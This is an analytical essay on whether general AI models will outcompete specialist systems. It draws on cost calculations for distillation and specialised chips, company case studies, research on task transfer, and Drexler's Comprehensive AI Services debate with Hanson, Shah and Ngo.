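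Distillation can make *B* very small. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained a small model, Gemma-3-12B, to identify types of brain bleed in written reports of head scans. Gemma is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI, labelled 2,000 real reports. After training on these labels, Gemma matched GPT-4o on 100 test reports. The labels cost $4.88 and the training run cost $1.17. Processing a report then cost about $0.00016, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o. Mansuri and colleagues calculate that a hospital processing about 900 reports a year would recover the build cost in three years.

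Their calculation assumes that the hospital keeps the chip busy for 4,000 hours a year, but 900 reports a year would occupy it for only 12 minutes. A hospital that bought the $8,000 chip for this task alone would need about 1.1 million reports a year to recover its price over the same three years. The $6 build cost also leaves out the researchers' time, the radiologists who labelled reports for testing, and the other training runs in the experiment. Including the computing cost of all 20 runs raises the original break-even from 900 reports a year to about 10,000.

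Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. Both models were poor at recognising old bleeds. When GPT-4o wrote the training reports as well as labelling them, the small model did no better than it had before training. A hospital that distils a model this way pays less, keeps patient records on its own computers, and has a model that won't change without warning. To do better than the general model, the small model would need to learn from more than the general model's answers.

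### The comparison with computer chips

Computing has already gone through a similar contest. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, ask when it is better to buy a specialised chip than a general processor that can run any program. The specialised chip is faster but more expensive, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the same money, a buyer could buy a series of general processors, each better than the last.

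Let *T* be the number of years for which the money would keep the buyer supplied with general processors, and *λ* their yearly improvement. The specialised chip does more work in total if its speed advantage at the start is at least

((1 + *λ*)ᵀ − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *λ*)).

Thompson and Spanuth assume a fixed cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 per chip, and a new general processor every four years. With *N* specialised chips to share the fixed cost, *T* comes to 2 × (1 + 600,000/*N*) years. They then calculate how many chips the maker has to sell at two rates of improvement, which are those of general processors' performance per dollar in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013:

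| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The lowest figures are too optimistic. With only 15,000 chips, *T* is 82 years, which is longer than anyone uses a chip. Even with 81,000 chips, it is about 17 years. But it is plausible that specialised chips were a poor investment while general processors improved quickly, and became attractive when that improvement slowed. Google spent tens of millions of dollars developing its chip for neural networks, and says the chip gained as much performance as seven years of ordinary progress.

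Electric motors specialised for the same reason. Around 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, and the Hamilton-Beach Company sold an $11.50 motor that could power various household appliances. Motors didn't improve fast enough for one design to be both cheap enough for a fan and strong enough for a blender, so appliances ended up with their own motors.

If the price of general AI halves every year, its performance per dollar improves by 100% a year, twice the fastest rate in the table. At that rate, a chip with a tenfold advantage would need about 370,000 sales. Rapid progress in general AI should therefore discourage companies from building specialist systems, but specialist models differ from chips in two ways. The maker of a specialist model can start again from the latest open-weight general model, so general progress improves the specialist as well as its competitor.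 A fine-tuned model can also cost much less than $30 million.

Switching costs also differ between specialised chips and language models. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting software for a specialised chip costs about $11 a line, or $1 million for a 100,000-line program. This discourages people from moving to a specialised chip, and later from moving back. IBM, Sony and Toshiba ended their Cell chip, which powered the PlayStation 3, three years after its first major use, partly because it was difficult to program. Language models take instructions in ordinary text, so replacing one with another is usually easier, although a company still has to test the replacement.

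Thompson and Spanuth worry that every user who leaves general processors takes away money that would have paid to improve them, which drives more users away. Something similar could happen in AI if companies move their simplest and most frequent calls to their own models. This would weaken the developers whose progress those companies rely on, unless someone else keeps paying for new open-weight models.

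### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents, programs that use language models and other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The paper counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

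Belcak and colleagues argue mainly that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. It might ask the model thousands of times to sort a request into a category or fill in the same form. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on the right chips and can train it to keep to the one format the rest of the agent's software expects.

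Developers can also use an agent's calls to a large model as data for training smaller models to replace it. Belcak and colleagues suggest that developers record these calls until they have 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They would then remove private information, group similar calls into tasks, and fine-tune a small model for each task, possibly by distilling the large one. They would repeat the process as people's use of the agent changes.

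They estimate that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. They based these estimates on what each agent does and did not test them by replacing the calls. If every call cost the same, replacing 40% of them at a tenth of the price would cut the bill by 36%, and replacing 70% at a thirtieth would cut it by 68%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the large model would still handle the difficult calls.

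Belcak and colleagues discuss the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. But in *Rethinking Scale*, Wang (2026) found that dividing work among a team of small models added overhead for limited gains. The study compared models with fewer than 10 billion parameters working alone, with tools, and in teams, and a single model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost.

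Another objection is that large providers can run their chips more efficiently. It is hard to keep a chip busy with one narrow task, as the hospital example shows, and a company that runs its own model needs people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this argument is serious and say "the jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models.

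Belcak and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and offers its own models and software for building such agents. The company invited criticism and promised to publish it. In a friendly letter on NVIDIA's page, a reader, Alexei Novikov, noted that some people expect large reasoning models to replace these carefully arranged agents altogether. That would leave fewer narrow calls to hand over to small models. Belcak replied that small models can reason too.

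Results since then depend heavily on the task. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, equalled GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks. Each success cost $0.0022 with Gemma on a desktop computer and $0.0327 with GPT-5, a 15-fold difference. Running Gemma on a rented cloud chip reduced the difference to about threefold. But on the harder command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), the best large systems succeed 87.4% of the time and the strongest small models 28.8%.

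A cheap model that often fails can be expensive. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, and each failure costs *L* to notice and put right, the average cost of a success is

(*c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*) / *q*.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 with the large system and 5 cents with the small one, and they succeed at the rates in *Blind Spots*. If failures cost nothing, each success costs $1.14 with the large system and 17 cents with the small one. If each failure takes up $1 of someone's time, each success costs $1.29 with the large system and $2.65 with the small one. The small system is cheaper only if a failure costs less than about 42 cents. This calculation favors the small system because it assumes that trying again will eventually work, and some tasks may be beyond that system however often it tries.

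### What cheap general models do to the calculation

The price of using a general system depends greatly on which one a company chooses. A full run of *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for construction finance agents, uses about 10 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one). This costs between $0.78 and $2.98 with the open-weight models it covers. The same number of tokens would cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $35 with Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Opus 4.8.

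These cheap models are general systems too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the leading closed model on a broad index of capability, at 60% of the price. On average, open-weight models are about four months behind. A specialist therefore has to be cheaper than an open-weight general model as well as the most expensive closed one. If the general model in the earlier example costs 0.2 cents a call instead of 1 cent, the specialist's saving falls from 0.9 cents a call to 0.1, and the break-even point rises from 222 million calls to 2 billion.

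The same applies to companies thinking of buying their own hardware. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) calculates that if a traffic authority runs more than 8 image queries an hour, owning a chip is cheaper than paying for GPT-4o. Owning is cheaper than paying someone else to host an open-weight model only above 309 queries an hour. One of the authority's tasks needs 200 an hour, so the hosted open-weight model is the cheapest option, at $29 a month.

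Owning hardware is much more attractive when the alternative is an expensive service. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) finds that a $2,000 graphics card running a small open-weight model pays for itself in under two weeks if it replaces Claude 4 Opus, and in three months if it replaces GPT-5. However, the small model performs about 3% worse than Claude 4 Opus and 12% worse than GPT-5.

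### Companies that train their own models

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, gave up training its own models and later returned to it. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, explained why on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026. While building Fin, its customer-service agent, the company fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and tried them on real customers. The fine-tuned models did no better overall than general models with well-written instructions. A much better general model seemed to arrive every quarter or two, so Intercom stopped investing in its own. In the terms used above, any advantage would have disappeared too soon to repay the cost of training.

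Reid said the change of mind came about because general models had become about as intelligent as the core task required, so further progress mattered less, and because open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had nearly caught up. Intercom also wanted finer control over Fin's behaviour, such as when it passes a customer to a person. Fin rewrites each customer's question before searching for an answer. Reid recalled that this step might have cost a quarter of a million dollars a month with a general model. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters saved almost all of that. Even if the model had cost $2 million to build, the savings would have covered that in about eight months.

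Soon afterwards, Intercom also replaced the general model at the centre of Fin. According to *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom's own model, Apex, took over from Claude Sonnet 4 for nearly all English-language chats and emails. Intercom figures reported by VentureBeat show that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as leading general models and resolves 73.1% of customers' problems, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Apex is still a large model, built from an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which Intercom won't name and expects to replace over time. Intercom then trained Apex on records of which answers had solved customers' problems, information that copying GPT-5.4 can't provide.

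The largest cost may be people. Intercom's AI team grew from about 6 to 60 in three years. If each person costs $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the team costs $30 million a year. Fin resolves nearly 2 million problems a week, so the team costs about 29 cents per resolved problem, for which Intercom charges 99 cents. The team also does other work, so only part of this is a cost of Apex. But a company with a hundredth of Intercom's volume could not afford such a team.

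Tunguz, an investor, suspects in *Would you choose one software over another* that Apex's lead will be temporary because general models will keep improving. A shortage of chips could prolong the lead by making general models more expensive to run. Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, thinks general models already have more intelligence than customer service needs, so further improvement won't help them much. This seems reasonable for routine questions but less so for difficult ones, since Fin still leaves about a quarter of problems unresolved.

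Running costs became an emergency for Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. At minus 50%, those costs are $1.50 for every $1 of revenue. The margin became positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

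Most companies haven't gone this far. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found several executives experimenting with open-weight models, but an AI chief at the consulting firm PwC had not yet seen clients use them at scale. The known cases probably make training a model look better than it is, because companies announce the models they launch more often than the ones they abandon.

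Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, had a strategic as well as a financial reason to build its own model, because it was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while paying both for their models. In March 2026, it released Composer 2, built on an earlier Kimi model (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Its successor, Composer 2.5, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked second on cost per task in independent tests.

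The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the computing budget went on Cursor's additional training to adapt the Kimi model. In Barnett's terms, *A* was several times larger than the original model's share of the cost. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation, so it will have to pay for training the base model too.

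## How training on many tasks helps or harms performance on one

Sharing one model among many tasks saves money only if the model does each task well enough. Training on other tasks can improve performance on the task a buyer cares about (transfer) or worsen it (negative transfer). The outcome depends mostly on how closely the tasks are related and on how much data and capacity the model has.

### How other tasks help

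A small statistical example shows when data from elsewhere are useful. Suppose a courier wants to estimate the average delivery time in one city, where individual deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The courier also has records of 10,000 deliveries in a second city, where times vary just as much but the average is one minute longer. The courier can ignore the second city, pool all the records as if they came from one place, or give each city's average the best possible weight. The expected squared errors are:

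| Records from the first city | First city only | Pooled | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

With 25 records, the second city's data help a lot, even though they are slightly wrong. With 10,000, they add almost nothing, and pooling makes the error about 25 times larger. If the courier has *n* records from the first city and *m* from the second, deliveries have standard deviation *σ*, and the averages differ by *d*, pooling helps only when

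*d*² < *σ*²(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

Training a large model is far more complicated, but this is one reason to agree with Ngo that specialists should stay ahead longest where there is plenty of data on the task itself. Fine-tuning is a rough way to improve the weighting, because the model learns from broad data first and from the task's own data last.

In *Biology-Instructions*, He, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called ChatMultiOmics on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and protein sequences. They then gave it 1,000 examples of each of four new protein tasks, while a rival protein model had trained on 46,000 to 116,000 examples of each. ChatMultiOmics beat the rival at describing the reactions that proteins speed up, by 0.60 to 0.52, and came fairly close on the other three tasks, scoring 0.36 to 0.44 against 0.43 to 0.46. Training on related tasks seems to have made up for most of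 the missing examples, although ChatMultiOmics also had a newer base model.

Broad training alone did not help GPT-4o, which scored close to chance on most of the 21 tasks, about as poorly as its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. It had learned a great deal of biology from text but could not connect this knowledge to the sequences. He and colleagues fine-tuned their model on questions and answers about sequences, but it stayed near chance on many tasks unless they had first trained it on raw sequences.

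A general model can also do better than the people it learns from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts made different mistakes, so the right answer was usually the most common one. The model outperformed the experts only when it always gave its most likely answer. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

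In a second experiment, the experts wrote more often about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model could become highly accurate even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer.

The specialists in these experiments provide training data and are not rival AI systems. A specialist system that learned from many people in one field would also benefit from their mistakes cancelling out. Only the ability to combine knowledge from different fields clearly favours a general system.

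### How other tasks get in the way

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Each task has a gradient, the direction of change that would increase its loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If two tasks have gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂, a small step of size *η* for both tasks changes the loss on the first by about

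−*η*(|*g*₁|² + *g*₁·*g*₂).

The |*g*₁|² term is the improvement from training on the first task alone. The *g*₁·*g*₂ term is positive if the second task moves the parameters in a similar direction to the first, and negative if it moves them in an opposing direction. If it is negative enough to outweigh |*g*₁|², performance on the first task gets worse.

A larger model has more capacity to keep conflicting tasks separate. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a general science model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an example from machine translation, where a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times larger than a model for one pair. This is still smaller than hundreds of separate models combined, so the languages must share a good deal. But adding languages without enlarging the model would probably reduce translation quality.

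Models can also confuse one task with another. He and colleagues found that theirs did because some tasks had far more data than others, so they put a label naming the task in front of 30% of the training questions. The Intern-S1-Pro team had trouble mixing scientific records with ordinary text, so they rewrote tables as sentences, varied the instructions and added worked reasoning to bare answers. They also gave scientific and general data different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the text. The team reports that these changes made training more stable and reduced the conflict between the two kinds of data. Negative transfer is therefore partly an engineering problem, although the separate prompts make the general model behave a little more like two specialists with shared parameters.

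### The generalist theorem

Dalla Riva (2026) proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that a generalist that reaches the minimum possible loss across a mixture of tasks matches each specialist on that specialist's task.

The minimum is usually above zero, because some text is unpredictable even to someone who knows everything relevant. Call a model's loss above this minimum its excess. If we hold fixed which situations the model can tell apart, and assume it makes the best use of those distinctions, its excess on an equal mixture of *T* tasks is the average of its excesses on the separate tasks:

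Δ(mixture) = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ*) / *T*, where *t* = *T*.

An excess can't be negative, so a generalist whose average excess is zero has zero excess on every task. No specialist can do better than that, so the generalist ties with a perfect specialist and beats an imperfect one.

The theorem also describes what specialists lose. A spam filter doesn't need to distinguish complaints from compliments, so it may treat them alike. If it does, it will do worse than the perfect generalist at customer service, where the difference matters.

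Real models may not meet the theorem's condition, and nearly meeting it guarantees much less. If the average excess across 1,000 tasks is 0.01, the excess on one task could be as high as 10 if it were zero on all the others.

Limited capacity is one obstacle to learning many tasks. Each new task may require the model to make new distinctions, and Dalla Riva proves that a model too small to make all of them must have some excess loss.

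Limited data and a preference for simple solutions can also make a model overlook distinctions that few tasks need. In Dalla Riva's version, a model keeps a distinction only if it reduces the average loss by more than *β* × *h*. Here *β* is the strength of the preference, and *h* measures how evenly the distinction divides the cases, with a value of 0.69 for an even split. If *β* is 0.01, a distinction that divides the cases evenly has to reduce the loss by more than 0.0069. A specialist would keep such a distinction if it reduced its loss by 0.1. A generalist trained on an equal mixture of 15 tasks, only one of which needed the distinction, would drop it because the average reduction would be 0.0067. Dalla Riva does not claim that real training follows this rule exactly.

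A model may also make a distinction internally but fail to use it when it answers. Letting the model reason for longer can help, but it can't supply a distinction the model never learned. Fine-tuning can teach the model that distinction, but because this changes the model, the theorem no longer applies directly, since it assumes one fixed model for all tasks.

One of Dalla Riva's experiments suggests that a small share of relevant data can provide much of the benefit. Dalla Riva trained tiny language models on programs in Lisp, a language full of brackets, and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. The test measured how much more predictable correct code was to a model than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when 10% did, and 0.78 when all of it did. So a tenth of the relevant data gave more than half the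 benefit, although matching brackets is much simpler than most jobs.

### A general science model against a biology model

The Intern-S1-Pro team compared their model with ChatMultiOmics on all 21 tasks from He and colleagues. Both models were trained on the same underlying biological data. Intern-S1-Pro, the larger and more general model, averaged 52.45 to ChatMultiOmics's 39.24 and scored higher on 17 tasks.

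| Task | Biology model | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Whether an antibody neutralises a target | 10.26 | 44.76 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Whether an RNA and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Family of a non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |

The fluorescence task is to predict how brightly mutated versions of a glowing protein shine. Models train on versions with few mutations and are tested on versions with four or more. The score is a rank correlation multiplied by 100, so the biology model's 2.57 means its predictions had almost no relation to the true order of brightness. The general model therefore beat a specialist that had failed at the task. Without fluorescence and enzyme function, the general model's average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8.

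*Intern-S1-Pro* attributes the result to the model's greater size and stronger general reasoning. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two from each other or from those of other changes. ChatMultiOmics has 8 billion parameters, while Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion and uses 22 billion at a time. The team also rewrote the biological data in more fluent language and trained on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. A fairer test of breadth would be to train a second trillion-parameter model on the rewritten biological data alone.

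Reasoning may have contributed less than the team suggests, because Intern-S1-Pro took this test with its extended reasoning turned off. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) warns that training on long sequences with short answers encourages models to memorise which answer goes with which sequence, instead of learning the biology that connects them. A very large model may simply be better at such memorisation.

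The biological data mattered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0 on the same tasks and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2, both far below the small biology model, although they beat Intern-S1-Pro on many general tests. A strong general model may need data from a field before it can overtake the specialist models there.

ChatMultiOmics is also a fairly broad specialist, since it handles 21 tasks, and the comparison leaves out systems built for only one task. The comparison supports the claim that a large general model can learn more from specialist data than a small model can, but it doesn't show that breadth itself improved the results.

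### The 2026 case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop aiming for generality, because a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to beat the best specialist at either task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author.

They also argue that competition favours specialised systems. Species adapt to particular niches, and firms that perform poorly go out of business. Likewise, they say, people will neglect an AI system that is too expensive or inaccurate for their purposes and choose one that suits them better. But competition favours whatever serves buyers best, so it will favour a general system if that is cheaper or more accurate.

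In an older online debate on the same issue, one participant argued that economics and computer science both show that specialised methods are far better than general ones, so AI's effects would arrive one task at a time. Another asked why, in that case, specialised animals had not already taken every niche that humans now occupy. The second participant argued that specialised methods may be more efficient where they exist, but they are hard to invent, so often none exists.

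*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* develops the evolutionary argument using three scales, for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. By this argument, a being with a very low score on any one scale would lose to a more general rival. But as Ngo noted, animals have to be good at everything they need to do to survive, and AI systems don't face that requirement. A company can buy one system for translation and another for accounting.

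The analogy with human specialisation also has a weakness. People specialise largely because each has limited time to learn and can't copy skills from someone else. Once a model has learned both law and medicine, its developer can run thousands of copies with both sets of skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues' capacity argument is stronger. If energy is limited, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads its energy over infinitely many, because each task's share of that energy approaches zero. But real general systems need to cover only finitely many tasks, and some of what they learn is useful for many of them.

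Suppose a general model gets *K* times as much training computation as a specialist. A fraction *s* of it is useful for every task, and the rest divides equally among *T* tasks. Each task then benefits from this many times the specialist's computation:

*K* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*T*)

With equal budgets (*K* = 1), this can't exceed 1, so the general model can never outperform the specialist. If the general model has 100 times the budget and covers 1,000 tasks, it outperforms the specialist when *s* is above about 0.9%. The capacity argument is convincing for equal budgets but much weaker when the revenue from many tasks pays for a far larger model. The calculation assumes that computation is the limit on performance. Where a specialist is short of data instead, transfer gives the general model a further advantage.

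Goldfeder and colleagues also point to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Intern-S1-Pro uses eight experts per token, so only a small part of its parameters is active at a time, which reduces the compute needed for inference. Goldfeder and colleagues see the design as an acknowledgement that models achieve breadth by specialising internally.

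Specialised parts seem to help, but they don't make the whole model a specialist. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model train together, share the rest of the network and are delivered to the customer as one system. Dalla Riva proves that such a model, with fixed parameters, is still a single fixed function, so the generalist theorem covers it.

The experts may not divide neatly by subject either. The Intern-S1-Pro team built their model by copying experts from a smaller one and sorting them into groups. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, putting copies of the most-used experts in every group slightly improved performance, while giving the groups different experts reduced it by more than 20 points. The team suspects that every group needs some of the well-trained experts. If so, a few experts may be useful for a wide range of inputs.

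Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". This exception makes their claim hard to test, because they could describe any general system that beats a specialist as a collection of internal specialists. They cite AlphaFold as evidence for specialisation, but one specialist's success doesn't show that a general system with similar data and far more computation would do worse.

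They are less opposed to general systems than their paper's title suggests. They want AI that can quickly learn any useful task, and they expect it to acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data before it specialises. Developers who fine-tune foundation models already work roughly this way.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. All methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

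A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to guess the last. Any three digits are followed by 0 in one of the 16 possible sequences and by 1 in another, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases.

Now suppose the only sequences that occur are 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. A program that continues the pattern is right every time, while one that always guesses 0 is right half the time. The first does better because its assumption fits the sequences that occur.

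The theorems therefore show that no method can learn without some assumptions about its problems, but not that specialists beat generalists, since a specialist averaged over every possible problem does no better than any other method. The tasks people care about are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible problems, and a single system can do well on all of them if they share enough structure. It can also use different assumptions for different inputs, such as by treating a chess position differently from a legal contract.

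The argument about spreading limited energy over infinitely many tasks doesn't depend on the theorems, so it needs a separate answer.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that, over decades of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had eventually beaten methods that relied on people's knowledge of a subject. In chess, for example, researchers who tried to build in human understanding of the game lost to those who used massive search.

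The essay is about how developers build systems rather than how many tasks each system performs, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that general systems will replace specialist ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept its lesson and still favour specialists. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from specialising in proteins.

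This is consistent, although the lesson removes one advantage that specialists used to have. If expert knowledge built in by hand matters less, a specialist has to win through better data or by concentrating its capacity on one task. With AlphaZero, DeepMind used a general method to produce specialist systems. It used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

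## Replacing specialist systems, combining them or using them as tools

A large collection of specialist systems might cover as many tasks as one general system, and a general system can use specialists as tools, much as a person uses software. Either way, specialists could stay in use long after general systems become very capable.

### Drexler's collection of services

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is the fullest account of specialist systems working together. Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the idea that advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals.

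The model starts with the bounded service, a system that performs a defined task with limited resources and then stops. A translation service, for example, takes in a text and returns it in another language. Drexler expected the best translation systems to draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but one optimised for quality and efficiency would use that knowledge only for translating.

Developing a service is itself a task, so it can also be a service. It includes working out what a client wants, suggesting ways to provide it, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after feedback. Drexler keeps this work separate from the product. An online translator doesn't need an AI laboratory inside it, and the laboratory can use far more computation than any one translation would justify. The laboratory can also use data from every copy in use, just as a developer of driverless cars can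 pool data from millions of miles of driving a day.

Drexler argues that AI will take over this development work. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate whatever people still do in AI research. A sceptic therefore has to dispute the assumption that all human tasks will be automated. In 2019, programs could already search for better network designs and training settings, although people had to define what to search through. Automating AI research would make AI improve at an increasing rate without any single system rewriting itself.

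The collection as a whole provides general ability without any single service having to do everything, because it either contains a service suited to an unfamiliar task or can develop one. Drexler concluded that a self-modifying general agent would add little, and that the world would probably have highly capable services before anyone built such an agent.

CAIS is compatible with a fast takeoff, because a rapidly improving development service would rapidly improve everything it produced. It also doesn't require companies to train each service from scratch, the scenario Barnett criticised with the cost example. Services can share components as long as each finished service has a bounded task.

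### Lumpy innovation and lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson responds to Drexler by distinguishing two kinds of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few large advances, so that one small project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson had long argued that this is rare. Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks, which are lumpy if dividing them among several services is much less efficient than giving them all to one.

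Innovation can be lumpy when tasks are not, and vice versa. If innovation is smooth but tasks are lumpy, general systems will take over a wide range of work, but through steady improvement, and several companies may sell rival versions. A sudden advance could produce a burst of new specialist systems if innovation is lumpy but tasks are not.

Hanson compares the question about tasks to a firm's choice of what to make and what to buy. A car maker can make its own tyres or buy them from a supplier. Making something in-house tends to be better when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a main monopolist in each industry, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. Hanson suspects that people who expect one huge AI system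 are making a similar mistake. He adds that beginners in software overestimate how easily they can build a large system with little internal structure.

By the same reasoning, a general AI system should itself do the tasks that depend on a shared understanding of the situation, such as drafting a contract and answering questions about it. It should hand over tasks that are easy to specify and check, such as long calculations. But the comparison with firms may exaggerate the disadvantages of size. A large firm is inefficient partly because its managers can't know everything that thousands of employees know. A neural network doesn't have managers, although training it on conflicting tasks can also make it perform worse.

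### Services first, unified systems later

In a response that Hanson quotes, Rohin Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first. He reasoned that structured approaches, in which developers build a system from separate parts, tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he expected that once someone could build a single general agent, it would outperform the collection of services at most tasks.

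Shah's evidence was the success of end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to produce the final output directly from the input. Some older translation programs worked out the grammar of a sentence before translating it, whereas a neural translator learns the whole process from examples. Shah thought end-to-end methods had already won in computer vision and language processing and were starting to win in robotics.

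This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Shah drew. An end-to-end translation system still does only one task. The benefit of merging the steps within one task doesn't show that merging different tasks would help, unless those tasks have something in common.

Richard Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of specialist AI services, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. He argued that if many services need similar abilities, it is probably more efficient to put those abilities in one system. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts, and a collection would be uncompetitive if people had to understand every part and every connection. Combining services to perform a new task also takes a broad understanding of the world, which is much of what a general system would provide.

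Dividing a task among services can make it less reliable and slower. If each service passes on everything the next one needs 95% of the time, ten hand-offs in a row will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Peter McCluskey, another of Drexler's readers, gives the example of curing cancer. People would have to break the project into narrower goals and check each one, which might delay a cure by hours or months compared with an agent that pursued the whole goal.

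Ngo also sketched a scenario in which companies would apply AI services throughout industry. The services would master tasks that are as well defined as games or need as little thought as most physical labour. But they would never become comprehensive, because they could not do the hardest work, such as fundamental research. Meanwhile, other researchers would develop general agents, which would eventually overtake the services.

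A defender of Drexler's model replied that the system combining the services could itself be made up of bounded services. If so, the disagreement is about how well such a combination would compete with a unified agent.

### What language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler compared the report with what had happened. He thought its abstract model still fitted AI development quite well, even though the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

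Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex than a collection of services, but did not refute it. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that such agents would be more valuable than services.

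Drexler also concluded from fine-tuning that generality makes specialisation easier. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models.

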